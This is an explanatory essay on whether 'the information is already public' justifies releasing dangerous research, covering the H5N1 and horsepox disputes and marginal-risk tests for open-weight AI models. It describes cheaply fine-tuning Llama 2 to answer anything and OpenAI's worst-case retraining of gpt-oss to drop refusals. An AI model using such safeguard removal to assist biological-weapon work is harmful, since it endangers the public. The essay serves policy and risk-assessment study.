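# The "it's already out there" argument in dual-use research and open-weight AI

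## What does the argument claim, and what must be true for it to work?

Scientists and AI developers sometimes produce knowledge or tools that could help others do serious harm. When someone proposes withholding them, a common reply is that the information is already out there, so withholding it achieves nothing. Biologists heard this reply during the 2011–12 dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. It now comes up when AI companies decide whether to let the public download their models.

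Biologists use the term "dual-use research of concern" to mean legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined a broader term, "information hazard," as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments might handle such models, a developer cannot recall one after release, and users can get round its built-in safeguards. There are options between full release and full secrecy. Redaction means publishing a paper's conclusions while withholding the details needed to repeat the work. Controlled access means letting only approved or supervised people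 see the withheld information or use a model.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The people who might misuse the information can already get it, or something just as good.
2. Releasing it would not make it easier for them to find, understand or use.
3. If a release adds nothing to what those people can do, withholding it prevents no harm.
4. Withholding has costs, because it slows research and keeps knowledge from people who would do good with it.
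5. So the researcher or developer should go ahead and release.

Step 3 is hard to dispute, and step 4 is true in nearly every case, though the size of the downside varies a lot. Most of the argument's problems are in step 2, which people tend to leave unstated. A fact can sit in a specialist journal for decades without reaching anyone outside the field.

The phrase "already out there" also covers at least four different claims, and different evidence would sink each of them.

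Sometimes the speaker means that the same content is already public. Anyone can check this claim against the published record, and it is false if even one piece is missing, such as a step nobody had described or a result nobody had shown to be possible.

The speaker may instead mean that others will soon find it. Evidence that few groups are working on the problem, or that earlier rediscoveries took many years, would count against this forecast. Even if the forecast is correct, it only shows that withholding would delay access, and the value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with the time. For AI the delay looks short. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. But that gap is short partly because other developers chose to release their weights, so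 it is a weak reason for another release.

A third version of the argument is that released material cannot be recalled. This is almost literally true of downloaded weights. It would be false if only a few people held copies and would delete them, or if taking down the main source would leave most people unable to find another. The claim is a decent reason not to waste effort trying to recall old material. It doesn't support releasing something that is still private, which calls for more care because a mistake would be permanent.

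Finally, the speaker may grant that the information is new but say that easier routes to the same harm exist. To refute this, a critic has to show that the easier route is closed to the people in question or leads to a smaller harm. The critic can do this for smallpox, because most people have no easier route to the virus than making it artificially. Only two laboratories officially hold it, and research on it there needs permission from a World Health Organization (WHO) committee. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, pointed out that making the virus artificially would get round those restrictions.

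### The comparison as a formula

All of these claims compare a release with a baseline, the state of affairs that would hold without it: what people can find by web search, for example, or the AI models they can already use. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the baseline, and it later became the standard test for open-weight AI. When the potential misusers fall into several groups, it comes to

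marginal risk = the sum over groups of N × (q′a′ − qa) × H

N is the number of people in the group, q is the chance that a member obtains usable information, a is the chance that someone who has the information can act on it, and H is the harm. Primes mark values after the release.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 skilled people and 10,000 unskilled people would misuse a piece of published knowledge if they could. Nearly all the skilled people already know it. A new release gathers it in one place and raises the skilled group's q from 90% to 95%, while their a stays at 10%. The unskilled group's q rises from 0.1% to 1%, while their a stays at 0.1%. The table gives the expected number of people able to act. Its last row is for a release that also explains the material well enough to raise the unskilled group's a to 1%.

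| | Skilled (20) | Unskilled (10,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1.80 | 0.01 | 1.81 |
| Easier to find | 1.90 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Easier to find, and easier for the unskilled to use | 1.90 | 1.00 | 2.90 |

The information was "already out there" in every row, but the number of people able to act rises by about 10% in one case and 60% in the other. Because q and a are multiplied together, a tenfold rise in both makes the unskilled group's contribution a hundred times larger.

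The total for the group of 10,000 could also rise much further than the total for the 20 skilled people. If all 10,000 had the information and one in a hundred could use it, their total would be 100, whereas the skilled group's total would reach only 2.0 even if all 20 had it.

The fact that a document is public does not determine any of these values. For the marginal risk to be zero, q and a must stay the same in every group that matters, or be so low that the change is trivial. The value of a depends largely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey, so ordinary publication may barely change it. Researchers have tried to measure in trials whether an AI model that answers follow-up questions can change it.

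The formula is crude. The counts above treat everyone who can act as equally dangerous, which is surely wrong if skilled people would each do more damage. The formula also holds H fixed, so it leaves out any help the release gives defenders in limiting the damage.

### Which people would gain

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, reached much the same view of the two groups without the arithmetic. They argue that people can share easily discovered information widely if they expect only a few highly sophisticated bad actors, because those actors probably know it already or will work it out, and good actors may benefit. If they expect large numbers of unsophisticated bad actors, publicising even an easily rediscovered insight can be risky, because many of those actors would never have the insight on their own.

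The danger also depends on what people can do with the information. Even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is of little use without the resources of a state, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. The claim that people can already get the information therefore needs checking for each group separately, since it may be true of professional virologists but not of everyone else.

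Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use a similar idea, which they call counterfactual possession, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which asks whether publishing AI research leads to more misuse or less. Counterfactual possession is the extent to which an actor would have the knowledge even if the researchers did not publish it, for instance by discovering it independently. The more likely this is, the less a publication helps attackers or defenders. The worrying attackers are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a Goldilocks zone, capable enough to use the published work but not to have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe don't count the chance that some other researcher will publish the same thing. This seems right for anyone setting a norm for a whole field, because if every laboratory expects the next one to publish, they will all publish and so fulfill their own expectations.

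### Missing pieces and publicity

Dangerous projects usually need several pieces of knowledge, which complicates the claim that most of the content is public. Lewis and colleagues observe that one piece is less hazardous when many others remain unknown. It follows that a piece becomes more hazardous as the others become public. If a project needs five pieces and four are public, publishing the fifth completes the set, whereas publishing a second piece when only one is public leaves three unknown. If most of the content is already known, that can therefore be a reason for caution about the rest. The piece that is hardest to discover matters most, and it might be the tacit knowledge behind a technique rather than an experimental result.

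As Bostrom argues, discussing information that is already public can still do harm. Someone looking for a way to hurt people has a huge number of possible methods to search through, and Bostrom calls the risk created by merely pointing to a potent one an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues say that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological weapons programme. They also say that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful and started developing them. Each case gets only one sentence in their article, and motives are difficult to establish, so the examples make this effect plausible but don't show how often it happens. In the formula, a public warning of this kind can raise q by prompting people to look, and it may also raise N.

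The same mechanism can undermine secrecy. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. A public dispute over whether to publish something also draws attention to it.

### The horsepox dispute

In January 2018 the virologist David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues published a paper on how they had made the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to the virus that causes smallpox, which WHO declared eradicated in 1980. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox.

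In a CIDRAP news report from that month, *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, Evans said, "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field." The publisher's committee on dual-use research also ruled that the study relied on known methods. Thiel (2018) quoted this ruling in *Synthetic viruses* and added that other scientists had already reported the individual steps.

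Others in the field disagreed about the facts. Inglesby quoted Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on WHO's smallpox research committee, who said that the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. A later policy history, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, records that people had considered synthesizing such viruses infeasible until Evans's team did it. If so, the claim that the same content was already public is wrong on at least one point, because the proof that the synthesis could work was new. Inglesby also argued that even if the paper was no great technical advance, it was unwise to put the full details in one place.

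The team's own defence was more careful than the line about well-known facts. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) wrote that talented scientists do not need a blueprint, and that the work takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. The first claim gives skilled scientists a high q, and the second gives everyone else a low a. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) similarly concludes that publication might help only experienced actors. This argument is respectable, but it depends on the skill barrier staying where it is, and Noyce and Evans reported that gene synthesis had become about 250 times cheaper in ten years. The barrier may also be lower than they suggest, since the policy history describes the method as one that many molecular biologists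 could carry out.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, accepted that the possibility was hardly a secret among synthetic biologists. He objected that the news coverage made a connection most people would never have made themselves. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) argued more generally that each citation of or link to dangerous public information adds to a tragedy of the commons, even though it may seem nearly harmless. Together, these individually minor acts put dangerous technical details within easy reach of anyone. He deliberately left the citations out of his own paragraph on the subject.

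If Esvelt is right, judging releases one at a time can mislead, because several hundred mentions may change q noticeably even though one more mention has a negligible effect. He gives no measurements, so we can only guess how much a typical mention contributes.

The usual reply is that secrecy also hampers defenders. In 2013, for example, researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence for safety. As Lewis and colleagues recount, this severely limited the number of groups who could work on a countermeasure. It also made it harder to learn that the danger was smaller than it looked. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the original findings, including the one about antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues think wider disclosure might have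 done more good than harm in this case, though they set a higher bar for disclosing knowledge that could contribute to a smallpox release.

The horsepox work also had a benefit for defenders. According to the policy history, it led the US government and gene synthesis companies to consider stronger screening of DNA orders. Inglesby would not accept this sort of benefit as a justification, because anyone could then create a new risk to show that it exists. He wanted review to take place before the experiment, when there is no result to publish or withhold. American policy has since moved that way for federally funded work. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, bans federal funding for the riskiest experiments. Clemson University's summary, *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping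 High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), lists reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent among the kinds of work the policy covers.

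## How was the argument used over the H5N1 bird flu papers, and did it hold?

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and even more rarely spreads between them. According to WHO figures, about 60% of people with confirmed infections die. Many experts dispute that rate because it leaves out infected people who never see a doctor (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). In 2011, two research teams with US government funding reported altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

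### From Malta to publication

Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, before any journal had published it. The conference newspaper quoted him: "This virus is airborne and as efficiently transmitted as the seasonal virus." *New Scientist* reported that the virus also killed ferrets that caught it from animals in other cages. Sandman (2012), in *Science versus Spin*, traced the coverage and found no sign that Fouchier or anyone who heard the talk disputed these accounts at the time.

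That autumn the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The NSABB advises the government on dual-use research but has no power to censor it. In December it unanimously recommended redacting the methods and the specific mutations from both papers. The government would meanwhile work out a system of controlled access. *Science*, which had Fouchier's paper, and *Nature*, which had Kawaoka's, were willing to follow the recommendation. According to Holtcamp, *Science* insisted on a written plan for getting the details to responsible scientists. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days.

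WHO then held a meeting in Geneva in February. Its 22 participants read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They preferred full publication on public health grounds and agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers. But they wanted a plan for explaining the studies to the public and a review of laboratory safety before publication.

The two teams revised their papers, and the NSABB met again on March 29 and 30. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some further scientific clarifications. The government accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

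### Who said it was already out there

Several scientists opposed the redaction because they thought it would protect nothing. CIDRAP News' *Experts debate aspects of H5N1 transmission studies* (2012) reported that Daniel Perez, a flu virologist at the University of Maryland, said he respected the board's advice but thought it impossible to block access to the methods, because the two teams and other researchers had already published similar studies. Perez wrote that "these studies are a wake up call" to anyone complacent about H5N1, and he worried that restricting the information could slow work on vaccines and antiviral drugs.

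In a comment for *Nature*, which the University of Wisconsin–Madison summarised, Kawaoka argued that enough information was already public for someone to make a transmissible virus of this type. He expected the controlled-access scheme to overload legitimate scientists with applications without stopping anyone who meant harm.

The virologist Vincent Racaniello made a different argument on Virology Blog in December 2011: "Bioterrorists do not want to carry out an experiment; they want to instill terror." Nobody knew whether Fouchier's virus would spread between people, but the 1918 pandemic flu was known to do so, and its genetic sequence was "readily available" to anyone seeking a weapon.

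### The case for withholding the details

Kenneth Berns and other members of the board explained their reasons in a *Science* article of January 2012, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the potential harm to be of "unusually high magnitude" and feared that the details would help some person, organisation or government develop similar viruses. They also thought the public could get most of the benefit without the details, because the finding was mainly useful as a warning that H5N1 could adapt to mammals.

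Michael Osterholm, a board member, and Donald Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, disputed the supposed benefits of publication. CIDRAP News, which is published by the research centre Osterholm directs, reported their case. They argued that countries where H5N1 was common already struggled to detect outbreaks in poultry and could make little use of a list of mutations. Osterholm compared it to putting a new cover on a smoke alarm with no batteries. They also argued that vaccine developers could do their testing if a small group of researchers shared the data privately.

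None of this directly answers Perez, because someone can believe the methods are familiar and still think the remaining details are worth protecting. Much of the dispute is about exactly what was public, and the answer differs for different parts of the papers.

| | Public before the Malta talk? | Public under the redaction plan? |
|---|---|---|
| That the feat was possible | Apparently not | Yes |
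| The general approach | Yes | Yes |
| The exact mutations and full methods | Only in part | No |

### Testing the argument on each part

Berns and his colleagues wrote that until these experiments it had been uncertain whether H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals. The proof that it could was therefore new, and it was public by December 2011 only because Fouchier had announced it. Nobody could have withheld it by then, and the board did not want to. Virology Blog's *h5n1 facts not fear* (2012) summarised an article that disputed how new the finding was. The article called the choice of these two papers arbitrary, partly because government scientists had already published a study that bore a "striking resemblance, in principle," to them. If so, the finding was less of a surprise than the board members believed. But a resemblance in principle would not supply the details that the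 board wanted to hold back.

Perez was right about the general approach, which redaction could not have hidden from any competent virologist. The WHO report described the methods as widely used and not novel, and the board itself later referred to "well-known techniques."

The argument is weakest on the exact mutations. Kawaoka pointed out that some of them had already appeared in wild viruses, but not all had, and a reader of the earlier literature would not have known which ones mattered in combination. The WHO participants had a better reply. They thought knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing information fairly easily, since the teams had used no novel methods. Their prediction deserves some weight because they had compared the full papers with the redacted ones. But it applies only to knowledgeable scientists, and someone without the skill to find the mutations might still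 gain from being given the result.

A delay could have been useful even if experts would soon have rediscovered the details. Kwok-Yung Yuen, a microbiologist at the University of Hong Kong, made this point in *The fight over flu*, a set of comments by Fouchier and others. Yuen accepted that censorship would not stop rogue individuals or nations, but he supported the redaction because it would allow time to find and stockpile drugs and vaccines. He also wanted the directors of public health laboratories in WHO's surveillance network to receive the mutation data under a confidentiality agreement.

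Racaniello's comparison with the 1918 virus allows that the H5N1 details may be new, so it doesn't depend on any of this. It holds only if the 1918 virus is at least as easy to produce as Fouchier's virus and at least as harmful to people today, many of whom have some immunity to other flu strains. Racaniello gave a decent reason to doubt that Fouchier's virus would work as a weapon, but he did not show that the two viruses were equivalent. He conceded that no one could guarantee the new virus would be harmless in people.

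The history of the 1918 sequence also makes it an awkward precedent. In 2005, the NSABB reviewed two papers on reconstructing that virus and concluded that the journals should publish them. Last-minute concerns from US agencies and the health secretary nearly stopped publication, according to American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known*, but the papers came out that October. Six years later, Racaniello could cite the sequence as a reason not to worry about H5N1. Each approved release becomes part of the baseline for judging later ones, so a series of decisions that each look harmless can lead to a release that no reviewer would have approved at the start.

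There is also some tension between the claims that the information is already available and that publishing it is vital. If everyone who matters has the information, then public health officials have it too, and publishing it brings little benefit. Sandman noticed a similar problem in claims that H5N1 was not especially dangerous but that the papers were crucial for averting a horrific pandemic. Kawaoka's position can be made consistent, because a surveillance laboratory needs to know which mutations to look for, while an attacker might need only one workable route and might find it in the older literature. But then the details are new and useful, and the case for publishing them has to rest on the balance of harm and benefit.

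### Why the board changed its advice

In March 2012, the board gave two reasons for reversing its advice, neither of which was that the information was already public (NSABB, 2012). The revised papers did not appear to provide information that would immediately enable misuse, and new evidence had strengthened the case that knowing specific mutations could improve international surveillance. The board added that the global cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic depends on sharing information freely.

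The board does mention in its full findings that both teams used well-known techniques, but it treats this as a reason for more caution. In the same passage, it calls for guidelines and warns that other laboratories will probably consider more experiments of this type.

The judgment about misuse depended a good deal on what Fouchier now said about his virus. At a public meeting in Washington on February 29, he said that it did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air and that it spread less well than seasonal flu. Cohen (2012), in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*, compared these remarks with the ones he made in Malta and reported that Fouchier did not respond to a request to discuss the discrepancy. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies, said that the change was "overwhelmingly less about new data" than about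 making sure people understood the old data.

Fouchier said the original paper was clear on this point and the press had got it wrong. Michael Imperiale, a board member who had read the paper, disagreed: "We were led to believe by the paper that aerosol transmission is also lethal." Outsiders cannot settle this without the original manuscript, which has not been made public.

The clarification mattered to the majority, who concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They set the condition that the published paper not include any additional information that would enable someone to make such a virus. The six dissenters read the same revised paper and concluded that it was "immediately and directly enabling." They thought Fouchier's altered virus appeared as dangerous as the original strain, and they doubted that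 health officials could use the data any time soon.

The clarification probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. Cohen contacted seven board members after the Washington meeting, and all seven said that, on first impression, what they had heard did not change their views. By the end of March they had also received the revised papers, unpublished data on the virus's spread in the wild, and a classified security briefing.

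Board members had also lost their preferred option, redaction. Berns told Holtcamp that officials "found out they couldn't make redaction work," because there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them and no agency would take on the job. Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, likewise reported that officials had in effect ruled out redaction before the vote, leaving members to choose between full publication and none. Some of the 12 may well have preferred an option in between. The board still urged the government to develop a system of controlled access for future cases.

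In March 2012, the details were still confined to a small group of people. The government had found no workable way to share them with more people without releasing them to everyone. This practical failure is easy to confuse with the claim that the information was already out there.

Osterholm, one of the six, thought the process had been unfair. In a leaked letter to NIH, he wrote that officials had designed the meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred," though he did not allege a sinister motive. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he complained that the board heard no independent review of whether newer techniques would let people without great expertise or resources repeat the work. The experts who addressed the question did the same kind of research themselves. This criticism matters because the "already out there"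 argument is weakest for those less expert people.

NIH rejected the charge, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, said that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and sent no comments, that the board's members were impartial experts, and that they had discussed at length whether the papers would enable misuse. She answered the accusation of bias better than his question about who could repeat the experiments.

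### How reviewers have treated novelty since

In November 2012 the board published a fuller account of its reasoning, *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Venues or Modes of Communication*. It listed four attributes of H5N1 research that might justify redaction, delay or restricted distribution:

1. The research produces strains that pose a risk of substantial harm to populations of people or animals, for example because they spread more easily.
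2. The harm could come in the near term.
3. Countermeasures are unavailable, limited or vulnerable.
4. Misuse would take little or no additional information, and only readily accessible expertise, technology and materials.

The board said that a study need not have all four attributes, and that one might be decisive. It also included the decision tool it had used on the two papers. Reviewers using the tool start with the risks, first asking whether a paper provides "novel scientific information" that someone could misuse. They then consider whether this is one of the very rare cases in which no benefit could outweigh the risk. If it isn't, they weigh the risks against the benefits and decide what to release, when, and to whom.

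The opening question and the fourth attribute can lead to opposite conclusions. A paper that supplies the last missing piece of a dangerous project may look barely novel and still fully meet the fourth attribute. The board offered no rule for such cases beyond careful judgment.

The sociologist Brian Rappert argued in *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) that the usual way of reviewing papers makes this problem worse. He observed that reviewers assess one experiment or manuscript at a time, and to call it dangerous they must separate its contribution from everything known before. Because science is cumulative, that contribution usually looks small, and someone can nearly always point to earlier work that suggested the same thing. Osterholm had raised the same worry in his letter when he asked how the board would treat the next "incrementally changed manuscript."

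Reviewers have flagged very little research. Rappert reported that only three of 16,000 sampled manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals went to additional security review. The Nature Publishing Group received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, identified 28 as having dual-use potential and rejected none for that reason. Even among 785 NIH projects on especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, officials designated only ten as dual-use research of concern.

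These figures fit Rappert's explanation but don't prove it. Most biology papers are presumably harmless, and he offers other reasons for the low numbers, including scientists' limited awareness of how others might misuse their work and the lack of an agreed method for estimating the risk. He suggests that reviewers consider which whole lines of research deserve funding. The 1918 flu papers came at the end of a long series of funded and published studies, so reviewers had many earlier chances to ask what the work might lead to.

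American policy began moving towards earlier review during the dispute. A federal policy of March 2012 required agencies to check the projects they fund for risky work with 15 pathogens and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu. The funding ban in force in late 2026 goes further.

Scientists have occasionally withheld details on their own initiative. In 2013, researchers reported a botulinum toxin known as type H but withheld its sequence, after consulting several US agencies and getting the journal's agreement. They planned to withhold it until someone developed an antitoxin. The sequence was new and no effective treatment seemed to exist, so the case for withholding looked much clearer than it had for H5N1. But the secrecy delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it had seemed. Something similar happened with H5N1. For months the public argued about a virus that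 supposedly killed every ferret it infected, while almost nobody outside the two teams and the review process could read the papers and check.

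## How did the argument become a test for releasing open-weight AI models?

In October 2023, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio applied his worry about gathering dangerous facts in one place to AI models. They examined whether a model could do the gathering for people without expertise. Their paper, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would let more people obtain pandemic viruses, however good the built-in safeguards were.

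Their evidence came from an event at which 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, played bioterrorists. They had one to three hours to work out how to obtain the 1918 flu virus, whose published sequence Racaniello had cited during the H5N1 dispute. They questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, then the largest open-weight language model. One had Meta's safeguards, and the other was a copy that outside developers had altered to answer anything. Most participants stated their pretended aims openly, as instructed. The original almost always refused to help, while the altered copy nearly always tried to. Nobody obtained all the necessary information, though one person came very close. Altering the model had cost about $200, whereas Gopal and colleagues estimated that the computing to train it cost $3–6 million.

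### The missing comparison

In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) objected that the study had no comparison group using only the internet. Gopal and colleagues had compiled their checklist of necessary information from public sources, so experts could find it there, but nobody had tested how much of it the participants would have found with a search engine. In terms of the earlier formula, the study gave some idea of q′, the chance of obtaining the information with the model, but not of q, the chance without it.

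1a3orn also wanted evidence that a lack of information is what stops people. If laboratory work and materials make up 99.9% of the difficulty, a model that supplies information can remove only the other 0.1%.

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the information is already on the internet. They claimed only that models make it much quicker to understand, not that it is unobtainable elsewhere, and they wrote that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." 1a3orn replied by rewriting their passage with "Google search" in place of language models, turning it into an argument against search engines. The parody works against anyone who would ban whatever makes information easier to find, but it doesn't show that easier access has no effect. Search engines may well have helped some dangerous people too, and society accepted that for the sake of the benefits.

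In the comments under 1a3orn's essay, one of the study's co-authors conceded that a search-engine control would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and agreed that it did not show that existing open-weight models significantly increased the risk. The co-author was concerned about future models, which would act as "cheap domain experts," and asked whether sceptics would bet on language models having almost no effect on biology research over the next three to ten years. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that models only repeat textbooks, but a model could speed up ordinary research a good deal without getting a novice past the hardest step of a weapons project.

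1a3orn's best point, made later in the exchange, was that a closed model, which people use through its developer's website, will also answer most laboratory questions because they sound innocent. If that is right, withholding weights achieves little, regardless of what people can find on the web. The baseline for judging open models had begun to shift from search engines to other AI models.

### Six steps for judging a release

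A few months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this kind of criticism into a procedure. A complete assessment of marginal risk has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
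5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The study by Gopal and colleagues fully completed only the first step and partly completed the third, discussing the shortage of skilled people and existing immunity to the virus but not controls on buying materials. Kapoor and colleagues found no account of how someone might attempt bioterrorism without a model, and no comparison with the internet or with closed models whose safeguards users had evaded. They also found no evidence that the proposed remedy, compulsory liability insurance for developers, would work, and no analysis of the assumptions about future models. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong.

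The procedure doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight image models had considerably worsened the problem of fake sexual images, because they let non-experts make pictures of specific people. They judged the marginal risk to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, partly because defenders could use it too. That second judgment quickly became outdated. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes AI systems as very good, and perhaps superhuman, at hacking.

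The steps put the burden of proof on whoever says a release is dangerous. This is reasonable for models that are already public, since researchers can study what people do with them. The burden is much harder to meet for a model that nobody outside the company has used. Kapoor and colleagues noted that their procedure cannot settle a release decision by itself, because it has no way to weigh risks against benefits and leaves out risks that nobody has thought of yet.

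### How the baseline moved

The US government adopted the same test in 2024. In the *Background* chapter of its report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, set three conditions for a risk to count as marginal. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from search engines, smaller models and other technology, and greater than the risk from weights that developers had already released.

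NTIA stated in the report's *Public Safety* chapter that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over information on the internet for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This claim was stronger than the evidence allowed, since NTIA had called the comparison "unclear" a few paragraphs earlier. It also warned that future models might be different, especially if they became better at multi-step reasoning.

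The models did change. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that by August 2025 OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology. The company uses this label for models that can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, beyond the help they could get otherwise. Treating a model as High is a precaution and doesn't measure uplift in people, which researchers have tested separately. Even so, NTIA's sentence describes the models of 2024 and is no guide to those of late 2026.

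NTIA's definition has lasted better than its finding. The definition's condition about weights already released matters most, because the best model people can download changes every few months, while what they can find by web search changes slowly. As with the 1918 flu papers, each release then makes the next one look less risky. NTIA recognized this danger and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It added that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the release.

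### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI, for example, used the test when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI thought this missed the main danger, because people can retrain a model after downloading it. The company therefore trained private copies of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible at biology or cybersecurity, then tested them. It assumed an adversary who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not have built such a model from scratch.

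For biology, the team compared the altered copy with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. For cybersecurity, the team compared it only with o3.

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of four in-house tests and worse on the rest; about equal on outside tests | Worse on every test |
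| Open-weight models | Equal or slightly better on most in-house tests, clearly better on one | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Not measured |

SecureBio helped run the outside tests. The altered copy scored about three to five points higher on them than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In the hardest cybersecurity exercises, which simulate an attack on a whole network, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

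These results supported release in two ways. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its High level, so a model that did no better was presumably below it too. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what was available, and said this contributed to the decision to go ahead.

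The comparison with other open-weight models, if anything, overstated how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI did not retrain those models for the worst case, so it probably underestimated what people could do with them. This makes the finding that gpt-oss added little more believable. The comparison with o3 is less informative about risk, because OpenAI can monitor how people use a closed model and can withdraw it. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals to represent what an adversary might get by evading its safeguards, which assumes a fairly successful adversary.

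The study also measured the models' test scores, not what people achieved with them. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and there was no control group using only the internet. The study largely left out the question that critics had put to Gopal and colleagues. The new baseline was also already hard to keep up with. SecureBio's tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking because they came out after the analysis was finished.

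### When small additions accumulate

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described broad agreement among experts that openness should be judged by marginal risk. It also gave the main objection, which it called a "boiling frog" scenario, that small increases in risk keep accumulating.

Suppose a rule permits any release that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. Ten releases that each add the full 5% would raise the risk by about 63%, because 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63, and fifteen would more than double it, even though every developer kept to the rule. If people were willing to tolerate only 20% more risk than at the start, a limit on the total would rule out the fourth such release, because 1.05⁴ is about 1.22.

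The sum assumes that every release uses its full allowance and that defences stay the same. If better defences cut the risk by 5% after each release, ten releases would leave it slightly lower than it began. The *International AI Safety Report* states that developers or regulators need a stable threshold for tolerable risk, and that stronger defences can keep marginal risk low. Wallace and colleagues likewise advised developers to consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk, because a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release adds much risk. Rappert had found the same weakness in how biologists review manuscripts one at a time.

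The usual reply is that one developer's restraint changes very little. If an equally capable model is already available to download, anyone who wants to misuse one will use that, and the developer who holds back gives up the benefits of release without preventing the misuse. This argument holds only for models that are no more capable than those already available. In the 5% example, each model is slightly more dangerous than anything before it, so no developer in the series could honestly have used this defence. The argument also applies only to a single company, not to a government or a group of companies that could agree on a limit.

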